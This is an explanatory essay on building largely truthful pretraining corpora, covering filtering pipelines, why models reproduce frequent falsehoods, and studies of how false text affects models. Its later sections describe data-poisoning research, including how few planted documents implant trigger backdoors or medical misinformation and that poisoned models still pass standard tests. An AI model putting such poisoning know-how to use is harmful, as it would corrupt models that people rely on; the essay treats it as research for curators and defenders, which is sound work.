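# Curating largely truthful pretraining corpora when the boundary of truth is contested

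## What a truthful training corpus is

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, in which it practises that prediction on a huge collection of existing text called the corpus. Much of the corpus comes from the public web, where people write to inform, sell, amuse, persuade and sometimes deceive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) assume in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a training corpus "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". A truthful training corpus is one that a developer has chosen and prepared so that the picture of the world a model can learn from it is mostly correct. This definition leaves open what has to be true (each sentence, each document, or the model's eventual answers) and who should decide when informed people disagree.

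### What pretraining rewards

A language model predicts tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, differ in how finely they split it, so token counts from different developers are only roughly comparable. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, gives a training volume of 12.5 trillion tokens and notes that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers it compares.

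At each position in a document, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the penalty a little smaller, and repeats this across the corpus. Suppose ten documents contain the words "if you smash a mirror", and eight continue with "you will have seven years of bad luck" and two with "you will have to sweep up the glass". If we treat each continuation as a single unit and let *q* be the probability the model gives to the first, the average penalty is −(0.8 log *q* + 0.2 log(1 − *q*)). This is smallest at *q* = 0.8, the frequency of the superstition in these documents, regardless of whether either continuation is true.

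*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, said that smashing a mirror brings bad luck and that humans use 10% of their brains. The paper attributes such answers to GPT-3 being good at its training objective. It also argues, speculatively by its own account, that a larger model trained the same way would imitate human misconceptions at least as well. GPT-3 is now obsolete, and developers use later stages of training to correct such answers, but pretraining still rewards likely text.

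### From the web to a corpus

Developers usually build a corpus in five steps. First they crawl the web with a program that follows links and saves pages, or they take pages that Common Crawl, a non-profit, has already saved. They then extract the readable text from each page's code, deduplicate it by removing copies and near-copies, and filter out spam, gibberish and other text they judge to be poor. Finally they mix the sources, deciding how much web text, computer code, academic writing and so on the model will see, and how often.

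The order of filtering and deduplication varies. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents in detail an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers did a first round of filtering before deduplication. They started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Filtering with simple rules about blocked addresses, length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases and language left 38.8 billion, and deduplication left 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original number. The developers then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and used a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents, to divide each topic into 20 grades. Together with other sources, this gave a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens, from which they drew a training mix of 5.93 trillion. About three-quarters of the mix was web text, 13.6% was academic documents, 6.9% was code, and 0.04% was Wikipedia and its sister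 project Wikibooks.

Larger corpora exist. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) publicly released 15 trillion tokens of web text, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 23.8 trillion.

None of the steps in the Olmo 3 pipeline compares a statement with evidence about the world. Correctness affects the corpus indirectly, at the mixing stage. The developers trained many very small models on different mixes, measured how much probability each model gave to the right answers on a set of test questions, and used the results to predict the best mix. This procedure favours topics that help with the tests, especially science and software, but it doesn't separate accurate pages about a topic such as chemistry from inaccurate ones.

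The proposal that developers should choose training text for its truth is older than these pipelines. In 2021, when GPT-3 was the state of the art, Evans and colleagues suggested writing new texts and filtering existing ones for accuracy, with more weight given to textbooks, academic papers and legal texts; including texts annotated for truthfulness; and adding material such as maps, sensor readings and databases that helps determine whether a statement is true. They also predicted that AI systems would eventually generate most of the text on the web and make filtering harder. Parts of their proposal have since become ordinary practice. The developers behind *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, for instance, had a model score every web document for factual accuracy, alongside grammar, coherence, information density and several other qualities. Such a score is one model's opinion and does not verify the document's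 claims.

### True text, true answers and honest answers

Suppose a developer managed to train on nothing but true sentences. The model could still give false answers, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved for models that have had only pretraining. Their argument turns the model into a judge of statements. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors. Build a test in which half the items come from the (entirely true) source of the training text and half are errors picked at random from *E*. Count the model as accepting a statement if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, and as rejecting it otherwise. Then:

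rate of errors in the model's output ≥ 2 × (rate of mistakes on the test) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, and δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share those statements really have in the source. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For a fact such as a birthday, |*V*|/|*E*| is also small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A name doesn't reveal the date, so a model that never saw it does badly on the test and, by the inequality, will state false dates. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong. The result doesn't apply to a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, but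 such a model is useless for predicting text.

Cleaning the corpus therefore removes the errors that a model copies but not those that come from gaps in its knowledge. Conversely, a model can evidently learn something about which statements to trust from a corpus that mixes accurate statements with inaccurate ones. GPT-3 learned from text scraped from the web in bulk, misconceptions included, yet Evans and colleagues cite a score of 44% across a wide range of standardised tests, well above chance, and a correlation of 0.81 between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

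Honesty is a different matter again. Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if whatever it states is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if it believes only what is true:

- Truthful: for every statement *S*, if the system states *S*, then *S* is true.
- Honest: for every *S*, if the system states *S*, then it believes *S*.
- Undeluded: for every *S*, if the system believes *S*, then *S* is true.

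A system that is honest and undeluded must be truthful. Honesty alone is not enough, because a model that believes the mirror superstition and repeats it is honest but wrong. A system with no beliefs that never states anything meets all three definitions, so usefulness has to be a separate requirement. The paper prefers truthfulness as a public standard, partly because people can check a statement without first working out what it means for a program to believe something. Defining belief remains difficult. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities drawn up around a conference of more than 100 AI safety researchers and officials, notes that interpretability methods can sometimes determine what a system assesses to be true, and that honesty has no working definition where they cannot.

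Curating a corpus mostly affects whether a model has accurate beliefs. It affects honesty much less, because developers keep training the model after pretraining, often by rewarding answers that people like. If raters prefer a pleasing falsehood, or if the reward is based on clicks, the model can learn to produce falsehoods even if its corpus was clean.

The distinction also matters for testing. In *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026) separate tests of a dataset from tests of a model's output, and note that most existing benchmarks test output almost exclusively. A good result on such a benchmark is weak evidence about the corpus, for the reasons just given.

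### True documents with false sentences

Suppose a message spreads through a town: "The reservoir is poisoned, do not drink from the tap." The local newspaper prints the message, reports that the water company tested samples and found no poison, and names the person who made the story up. Everything the newspaper asserts is true, but the sentence it quotes is false, and after tokenization that sentence is a sequence of tokens like any other.

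Whether that page belongs in a truthful corpus depends on whether the curator judges sentences or whole documents. One of its sentences is false, but deleting it would leave an article that doesn't explain why a water company tested its reservoir. Judged as a whole, the page is fine as it stands. Deduplication can also separate a falsehood from its refutation. The *Olmo 3* developers removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from within documents while keeping at least one copy of each. A long rumour that many newspapers quoted in full might therefore be cut from some of the articles that refute it and survive on the page that started it. One remedy is to store the quoted sentence as a communication act, which records that someone said it and leaves open whether it is true. For fraud, Ferentinos and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of keeping information about a widespread scam,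 with suitable context, and leaving out the endless repetitions.

Pages that contain only true statements also commonly mislead readers. A page can list true reports of people who fell ill after taking a medicine, never mention how many took it and stayed well, and leave a reader with a false belief about its risks. Checking each sentence would find no error. Evans and colleagues deliberately excluded true but misleading statements from their narrow definition of truthfulness, because a standard that covered them would be too vague to enforce. A curator can adopt that definition but will still have to decide what to do with misleading pages.

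The truth of some sentences depends on where and when someone reads them. *Truthful AI* reports that GPT-3, asked for the closest supermarket, placed it at the corner of Main Street and Elm Street. That is presumably right for some Americans, but it was wrong in Oxford, where the question was asked. Who "the current prime minister" is also depends on the place and date. A corpus that stops at a given month holds many sentences that were true when people wrote them but have since become false.

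Much text is fiction, satire or opinion, which is neither fact nor error. A novelist who writes that a detective lives above a bakery in Prague has not made a mistake about Prague. A satirist imitates a news report and relies on the reader to see the joke, often with help from the masthead, which text extraction may remove. There is no agreed way to check an opinion such as "this is the finest bridge in Europe", though the same column may also give the bridge's length, which can be wrong. If all such text were removed, a model would lose most of what it could learn about stories, humour and argument. If it were left in with no sign of what it is, the model could learn to treat fiction as fact. The *Olmo 3* developers sorted their web pages by topic and not by format, so a news report, a satirical piece and an angry column about the same election could all end up in the same group.

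### Why the aim is a largely truthful corpus

The most obvious obstacle is size. A person who spent one second on each of the 9.7 billion web documents left in the Olmo 3 pool would need about 300 years. Automated checks are faster but also make mistakes. The *Singapore Consensus* also lists the web's many languages and the declining quality of its data as difficulties.

A curator can't rely only on text that careful editors have already reviewed, because there is far too little of it. All of the English Wikipedia and Wikibooks text in the Olmo 3 pool came to 3.7 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what the model trained on, and Wikipedia has errors too. Strict filtering can also remove the only mention of a true fact if that mention is in a doubtful document. According to the result about birthdays, this kind of gap produces false answers.

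Even with more time and money, curators could not check every claim, because nobody knows all the truths to check against. Some claims are settled, meaning that an accepted method of checking gives one answer and informed people agree on it. Others are contested, meaning that informed people still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Evans and colleagues give as examples the effect of minimum wage laws on unemployment and how common life is in the universe. They suggested that a system's statements on such questions be faulted for overconfidence but accepted if suitably hedged. They wanted to allow hedged dissent even on supposedly settled questions because judges can be wrong, and they worried that a fixed arbiter of truth might come under political control or entrench the beliefs of its day. A corpus seems to face the same danger, perhaps to a greater degree, because readers can dispute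 a statement but will not notice a document that a curator left out.

"Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. A similar standard is probably the best available reading of "largely truthful" for a corpus. On settled questions, claims made in a text's own voice should seldom be wrong, and never when a practical check would have caught the error. Contested claims should be presented as contested, and quotation, fiction, satire and opinion should remain recognisable as such.

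### The curator's decisions

The curator of a truthful corpus must decide early how much false text matters and which kinds do the most damage, because that determines how much checking is worthwhile. The next step is to sort claims by how they could be settled, since a boiling point, a date of death and the effect of a minimum wage call for different evidence. When the curator can't check a claim directly, they must choose an authority to rely on. Scoring and filtering documents come after these decisions, because scoring reliability requires a view of what reliable text looks like. The curator also needs a way to compare documents that contradict each other about the same fact.

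The curator can remove text that fails these checks, or keep it with a label, a lower weight or corrected wording. An uncertain statement can stay as a record of what someone said. Mathematical text can be checked with unusually firm methods, but the curator still has to judge how reliable it is and whether training on it improves a model's answers on other subjects. Governments and companies will have their own views on what the corpus should treat as true, and someone must decide how much those views count. The curator then tests the trained model and traces its errors back to the corpus, although some errors, like the missing birthdays, will not come from a false page.

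## What false text in the corpus does to the model

In the example of the smashed mirror, a model minimizes its penalty by giving the superstition a probability equal to its frequency in the documents. If pretraining did nothing else, a falsehood would do damage in proportion to how often it appears in the corpus. Experiments with small models suggest this is roughly true when many documents repeat the same falsehood in the same way. Scattered mistakes seem to do less harm, and models also learn to use the surrounding text to predict whether the next statement will be true. A curator needs to know about both effects to decide which falsehoods are worth the effort of finding.

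### Scattered errors and coherent errors

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, they contained coherent errors, meaning falsehoods produced by one consistent rule or story; here, the same false rule applied to every problem of a given type. Right and wrong solutions were equally common and had the same format, so a model had no basis in frequency or style for preferring either.

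After training, Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of every wrong solution that the error generator could have written for that problem:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(false)]

A model that only copies frequencies, and has seen the correct solution and one wrong solution once each, gives each a probability of 0.5. The generator could have written other wrong solutions (there were 12 possible ones per problem on average), but they never appear in the corpus, so the model gives them zero probability. The correct solution's share of the probability is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, however many errors were possible. A higher share suggests that the model favours the correct solution for some reason other than frequency.

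The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), had a share of 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with coherent errors. The second figure fell slightly below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. On problems where the lengths matched, it was 49.3%. So the model had a modest preference for the right answer over random errors and none over a coherent false rule. Models with 26 million parameters or fewer showed no preference in either case, but the measure could miss a slight one because very small models give so much probability to strings they have never seen.

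A natural explanation is that a model can learn the correct method once and use it everywhere, but has to memorise each random error separately. Coherent errors also follow a rule, so they are about as easy to learn as the truth. Krestnikov started from a version of this idea, that training favours the set of answers with the shorter description, but later withdrew the main evidence for it.

That evidence came from pairwise comparisons, which test the correct solution against one wrong solution at a time. Suppose half the answers in a corpus are correct and the rest are split evenly between two wrong ones. A model that copies these frequencies gives 50% to the correct answer and 25% to each wrong one, so the correct answer wins every comparison even though the model has no bias toward truth. The same thing happened when Krestnikov went from one false rule to two. The correct solution's win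 rate rose from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%. Another experiment used a single false rule that required the model to store between 1 and 64 constants. The correct answer's share against all possible errors did not rise with the length of the rule. It seemed to do better against longer rules only because the models had failed to learn them and had spread their probability over many wrong answers.

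The remaining evidence suggests that predictability matters. Krestnikov compared random errors with errors that depended on one visible digit in the problem, using larger models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The share for the correct solution was about 55–57% with random errors and 43–45% with digit-dependent ones. In the second case, the correct answer was still more probable than the specific wrong answer determined by the digit, so the models had not simply adopted the false system. They may just have become less confident in the right answer, but the saved results can't show whether they did. One false rule is an unexplained exception to the finding about coherent errors. It corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, and the share for the correct solution was 55.6% at 86 million parameters.

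When wrong answers differ from one another, they split the probability among themselves. This makes pairwise comparisons a poor measure of preference, but it is useful in practice because people usually see a model's most probable answer. If half the documents give the right answer and the others each give a different wrong one, the right answer is the most probable. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with coherent errors. Krestnikov notes that the splitting of wrong answers may account for some of this gap.

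Repeating a single falsehood has the opposite effect. When the coherent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, models preferred it in 72% of comparisons, and when it supplied 80%, they preferred it in 90%. These comparisons are fair because there is only one wrong form. Similar behaviour appeared in ordinary prose. Krestnikov made consistent substitutions in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mixture of original and altered paragraphs showed no preference for the originals.

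These are small models trained on artificial contradictions, and the paper makes no claims about commercial systems. Still, the results give curators a reason to worry more about a misconception shared by thousands of pages than about as many unrelated errors. They also show a weakness in checking by majority vote, which works well against scattered errors but can favour a coherent one.

### How a model can learn which text to trust

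Each solution in the mathematics corpus stood alone, but a statement in a real corpus usually comes with others by the same writer, and some writers are more reliable than others. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model groups the writers in its corpus into "personas", some of them truthful. Formal, encyclopedic prose might suggest one kind of writer, and a casual social media post another. Under this hypothesis, when a question resembles the text of a reliable persona, the model continues as that persona would. In support of this, the researchers found that they could predict from a model's internal state, before it answered, whether the answer would be truthful, and that training a model on correct answers about some topics made it more truthful about others.

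A model may not need stylistic cues to learn to tell true statements from false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that it can learn this simply because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They looked for this pattern in 2,913 English Wikipedia articles in which annotators had labelled the events mentioned as certainly true, certainly false or something in between. About 2.1% of the certain labels were "false". Two events from the same article were both labelled false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if false labels were scattered independently.

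This is weaker support than it sounds, because "certainly false" in the annotation scheme behind the labels probably means that, according to the article, the event did not happen. If so, a correct report that a planned strike never took place would count as false. The figures would then show that reports of things that did not happen cluster together, but provide little evidence about whether mistaken claims do. Mistaken claims plausibly cluster too, since a page that promotes one quack cure will often promote several, but the Wikipedia articles don't establish this.

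The theoretical part of the argument doesn't depend on those articles. Imagine a corpus of short examples, each containing two facts, such as the capital of one country followed by the capital of another. In a share ρ of the examples, both capitals are right. In the rest, both are picked at random from a long list of *A* cities. A model that has memorised the right capitals, but ignores the first fact when it predicts the second, should give the right city a probability of about ρ and spread the remainder over the list. Its average penalty, measured in bits, is about

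*H*₂(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂ *A*, where *H*₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

A model that checks the first fact can distinguish true examples from random ones. Its penalty is zero on the true examples and log₂ *A* on the random ones, or (1 − ρ) log₂ *A* on average. Checking therefore saves *H*₂(ρ) bits per example. Pretraining rewards anything that lowers the penalty, so it rewards tracking truth, even though nobody has labelled any statement true or false.

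Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a very simple model separates true statements from false ones. When the model processes a statement, it combines what it has memorised about the subject with the content of the text. The two largely cancel if they agree, but both remain if they disagree, which makes the combined signal larger. The model then rescales the signal to a standard size. The smaller signal after a true statement is magnified more, along with whatever else is in it, including the model's prediction of the next fact. The model is therefore more confident in what it has memorised after a true statement than after a false one. Learning happened in two stages. With 99% true examples, the model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches, but its internal states did not separate true examples from false ones until about batch 7,500.

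Large models show some of the same behaviour. The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on sentences about which languages people speak. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after true ones. They also found a direction in the model's internal states that distinguished true sentences from false ones. Shifting the states along this direction tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after misleading sentences.

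In this work's simple model, though, "true" describes only the attribute that the corpus usually gives for a subject. If most of the corpus repeated a misconception, the same mechanism would treat the misconception as true and a page correcting it as unreliable. On a contested claim, it would at best follow the majority view. Recognising unreliable text therefore depends on most of the corpus being right about the facts the model uses for checking.

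### What a very clean corpus fails to teach

The formula has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants a truthful corpus. If half the examples are true, then *H*₂(0.5) = 1, so checking saves one full bit per example. At 99% true, the saving is

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 ≈ 0.08 bits.

When 99.9% of the corpus is true, recognising false examples saves an average of about 0.01 bits, and at 100% it saves nothing. Recognising a single false example saves more in a cleaner corpus, because the model assigns that example a lower probability, but false examples are so rare that the average saving shrinks. Training on a very clean corpus therefore rewards a model less for learning to tell true text from false.

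When all the training text is true (ρ = 1), whether a model learns to separate true statements from false ones depends on whether training can change its attention, the mechanism that controls which earlier tokens affect a prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues first fixed the attention so that it always averaged over everything the model had read, and the model still learned the distinction. When they let training adjust the attention as well, the model came to rely only on the current token, because earlier facts never helped it predict later ones. It therefore could not detect a false statement in its context. When 99.9% of the text was true, the model with trainable attention did learn the distinction, but it took longer than at lower shares of true text.

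This is not a reason for curators to add falsehoods, because no web corpus is likely to be anywhere near 99.9% true. The same reasoning suggests that the kind of falsehood matters. A page full of false claims gives the model plenty of evidence that the page is unreliable, but a single false sentence on an otherwise accurate page gives hardly any. It also weakens the link between the truth of neighbouring statements, which the model could have learned from. If that is right, a filter that removes whole sites of obvious nonsense leaves behind the errors that are hardest for a model to discount.

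Work on toxicity, meaning insulting or hateful language, provides some evidence that a model can benefit from bad text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a clean web corpus mixed with text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. They then reduced toxicity by steering, which means finding the internal directions associated with toxic text and pushing the model away from them as it writes. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and the last two columns give the prediction penalty on ordinary web text, where a higher figure means the model predicts that text less well.

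| Steering | Toxicity, clean corpus | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Penalty, clean corpus | Penalty, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With even weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, and it lost much less of its general ability. Li and colleagues argue that this happens because a model that has seen more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, so steering disturbs the model's other representations less. The benefit peaked at 10% 4chan data. It also appeared with direct preference optimisation, a common method of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers, in place of steering.

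The researchers leave other features to future work, so it is unknown whether the result carries over to falsehood. An insult is usually recognisable from its words, but "the treaty was signed in 1922" looks the same whether or not the date is right. A model may therefore need to know a good deal about the subject before examples of false text can teach it anything general. The 4chan text also came from one distinctive source, which made it easy for the model to tell apart. The safest lesson for a curator is that false text does the least harm when the model can recognise it as false. That favours keeping a rumour together with its refutation, or marking doubtful text with its source or quality (metadata conditioning), over including such text unmarked.

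### How much false text it takes

The clearest evidence on how many false pages it takes to change a model's factual answers comes from studies of poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants text in a corpus to alter the model's output. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated such an attack on The Pile, a public text collection that many developers have used. They replaced a small part of the training text with AI-written articles containing medical misinformation, trained models on the result, and compared them with models trained on the original.

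The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes tests on models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 31.4 billion tokens, and models with 4 billion parameters, trained on about 105 billion tokens. For some of the smaller models, false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text. The researchers gave each model an opening, such as the name of a treatment followed by "risks", and judged whether its continuation could harm a patient.

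The best-known result concerns a much lower dose: replacing just 0.001% of the training tokens with misinformation made a model more likely to produce harmful medical statements. According to the paper, as quoted in Tangermann's press article *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 false articles about vaccines raised harmful content by 4.8%. The article's headline, "the whole thing becomes compromised", overstates a rise of that size. More worryingly, the poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the standard tests of medical knowledge. Those tests include professional examination questions from all of medicine, so presumably few questions touched the topics the false articles covered.

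For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of FineWeb, 0.001% would be 150 million tokens. At about 500 tokens per article, as in the vaccine experiment, that is about 300,000 articles. An organised campaign could publish that many, but that would take much more work than writing 2,000.

However, the planted articles' share of the whole corpus is a poor measure of how much they could affect the model, because most of the corpus has nothing to do with vaccines. If one token in 10,000 came from text about vaccines, the planted articles, at one token in 100,000, would make up a tenth of the training text on the subject. For a disease that the corpus rarely mentions, the same number of planted articles could easily outnumber the accurate ones.

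Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, controlled this second quantity, the share of false text among statements about the same fact. They used continual pretraining on finished Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Developers use this further training on new text to update a model's knowledge. The new text covered only 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France, each paired with one plausible false alternative, such as Marseille. Both versions appeared in many styles, from news reports to forum posts.

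When 10% of this text was false, the models preferred the false answer in 5–9% of cases. At 50% false the figure was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it was above 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The share of unclear answers stayed fairly stable, so the models were mostly switching from the right answer to the wrong one rather than becoming unsure. For a given fact, a model often kept its preference through a long stretch of training and then switched within a short one.

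Some results suggest that the models had learned more than specific wording. They also gave the false answers when questions were put in other formats, and early in training they could produce fluent justifications for them. When Churina and colleagues asked in Russian about facts the models had been trained on in English, correct answers also became rarer, but the models gave unclear answers more often than the planted ones. Scores on TruthfulQA, a widely used test of common misconceptions, remained largely stable, which again shows that a general test can miss damage to a model's knowledge of particular facts.

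A 10% share in this experiment means a tenth of a corpus that contains only these facts, which is far larger than the share any one falsehood would have in an ordinary corpus. The models were also small, and they received the new text in a concentrated burst, without the varied text that would normally surround it. Within those limits, the results suggest that a well-established fact can survive a minority of contradictions but becomes vulnerable as the false version becomes nearly as common as the true one. Every false document about a given fact repeated the same wrong answer, so the study leaves open whether the same number of documents giving different wrong answers would have had as much effect.

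### Planted triggers and planted beliefs

Another much-cited result seems to imply that the size of the corpus offers no protection. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, in proportion to model size. Into each corpus they put 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on every model with 250, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest corpus, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens.

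There is good reason to doubt that the same holds for false beliefs. If it did, curation would be close to hopeless, because 250 documents would be about one in 39 million of the 9.7 billion web documents left in the Olmo 3 pool after deduplication, and someone reading random samples would almost certainly never find one. But a trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so adding more clean text doesn't teach the model a different response to it. A false belief about vaccines has to compete with every accurate page on vaccines, and a bigger corpus usually contains more of them. Krestnikov's results on repeated false rules and those in *Layer of Truth* both suggest that whether the model adopts a false belief depends heavily on the proportion of false to accurate text.

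Souly and colleagues tested a narrow range of behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones would need more documents. In a separate experiment, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the trigger's effect. They did not test whether planted behaviour survives the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

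Some claims fall between the trigger phrase and the well-known fact because the corpus hardly mentions them, such as the history of a small company, the side effects of an obscure drug or the record of a local politician. Almost no other text might contradict a few hundred planted documents on such a topic, which would make them much more like documents that plant a trigger. This is an inference, since neither study varied how well the rest of the corpus covered a planted claim. If it is correct, a curator should worry less about the overall percentage of false text than about the topics where reliable pages are scarce. Honest mistakes on those topics would also go largely uncontradicted. For example, if only two pages discuss a village's founding date and one copied it wrongly from the other, the model has no majority to follow.

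### Errors that no false page caused

A model can get rare facts wrong even when every page in the corpus is accurate, as the result about birthdays showed. Kalai and Vempala reached a similar conclusion earlier, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). In both works, the error rate depends on how many facts the corpus mentions exactly once.

Facts seen only once matter because they indicate how much the model has not seen. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements about people's birthdays, and 200 of them each concern a person who appears in no other statement. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the person it describes appears nowhere in the other 999. A new statement from the same source is in nearly the same position as the one we removed, so there is about a 20% chance that it will concern someone who does not appear in the corpus. This is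 the Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians also use to judge how many species a survey has missed.

Pretraining teaches a model to write text with the same general make-up as its corpus. About a fifth of the birthday statements in such text should be about people whose birthdays the model has had no chance to learn. The model knows what names and dates look like, so it can write an ordinary sentence about these people, but it has to guess the date.

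The argument applies to arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala found no such statistical reason for errors about facts that appear repeatedly, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic, where a model could in principle learn the rule. Models do make mistakes in arithmetic, but for other reasons, including limits on what a given design can represent. Kalai and colleagues illustrate such a limit with an old kind of language model that chooses each word by looking only at the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" should continue with "his mind". Both end in "out of", so the model treats them identically and must get at least one of them wrong at least half the time, however clean its corpus is.

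Developers can reduce such errors after pretraining by teaching a model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a correct answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score nothing, a model that guesses someone's birthday will do better on average than one that admits ignorance, even though the guess has only a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

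Deleting a doubtful page prevents the model from learning any true facts that appear only on that page. Repeating the remaining pages in training doesn't make up for the loss, because they don't contain those facts. The loss is small when the page repeats familiar material, since other pages cover the same facts. It is greatest on thinly documented subjects, where there are also the fewest pages to contradict a false claim.

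## Sorting claims by how they could be settled

A curator's first practical step is to ask what people who dispute a claim disagree about and what would settle the dispute. A fact-checker can look up the date of a treaty but can't establish by reading whether a wine is pleasant, so a verdict on the wine would be meaningless.

### Six kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
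| Provable | Someone can derive the claim, or its opposite, from stated axioms and definitions | 0.999…, with endless nines, equals 1 |
| Measurable | Different people who measure under the same conditions get the same result, within a margin of error | Water boils at 100 °C |
| Empirical, with incomplete evidence | People can describe evidence that would decide the matter, but nobody has it | A daily glass of wine protects the heart |
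| Dependent on a definition | The disagreement vanishes when each side replaces the disputed word with what it means by it | The United States was in recession in early 2022 |
| Dependent on time or jurisdiction | Adding a date and a place lets both sides be right | The voting age is 18 |
| Value or taste | The sides agree on the facts and on what the words mean, and still disagree | Sushi is delicious |

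Adding a date, a place and a definition to each claim is a useful first step because it takes little effort and resolves many apparent contradictions. The voting age has been 18 in American national elections since 1971 and 16 in Austrian ones since 2007, so two pages that give different ages may both be accurate. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level but at around 88 °C in La Paz, so a claim about its boiling point needs a pressure before anyone can test it. American output fell in each of the first two quarters of 2022, according to the official estimates at the time. That is a recession by a popular rule of thumb, but the committee of economists that dates American recessions also looks at jobs and incomes, and it did not declare one.

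Proof settles the claim that 0.999… equals 1, even though people have argued about it on web forums for years. If the two numbers differed, the gap between them would have to be smaller than every positive number, and no two different real numbers are that close.

The claim about wine is contested because most studies compare people who chose to drink with people who chose not to, and the two groups differ in other ways. A long trial that assigned people at random would do much to settle it. Some historical claims are harder to settle. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, asks how far a desire to intimidate the Soviet Union influenced Harry Truman's decision to drop the atomic bomb, and assumes that the question has an answer even though well-qualified historians disagree about it. Settling it would take a record of Truman's motives, which may never have existed,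 so the claim could stay contested permanently.

Two further claims fit none of the six kinds cleanly. "Singapore is a democracy" is hard to classify as a matter of definition, because people who have spelled out their definitions still argue about which one should count as democracy. "Truman's decision was morally justified", which Kelly also lists, doesn't fit neatly among matters of value. It depends partly on facts, such as how many people an invasion of Japan would have killed, and many people believe that moral questions have right answers in a way that questions about sushi do not. A curator can check the factual parts of such claims separately, but still has to decide what to do with the rest.

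### What "true" means for different claims

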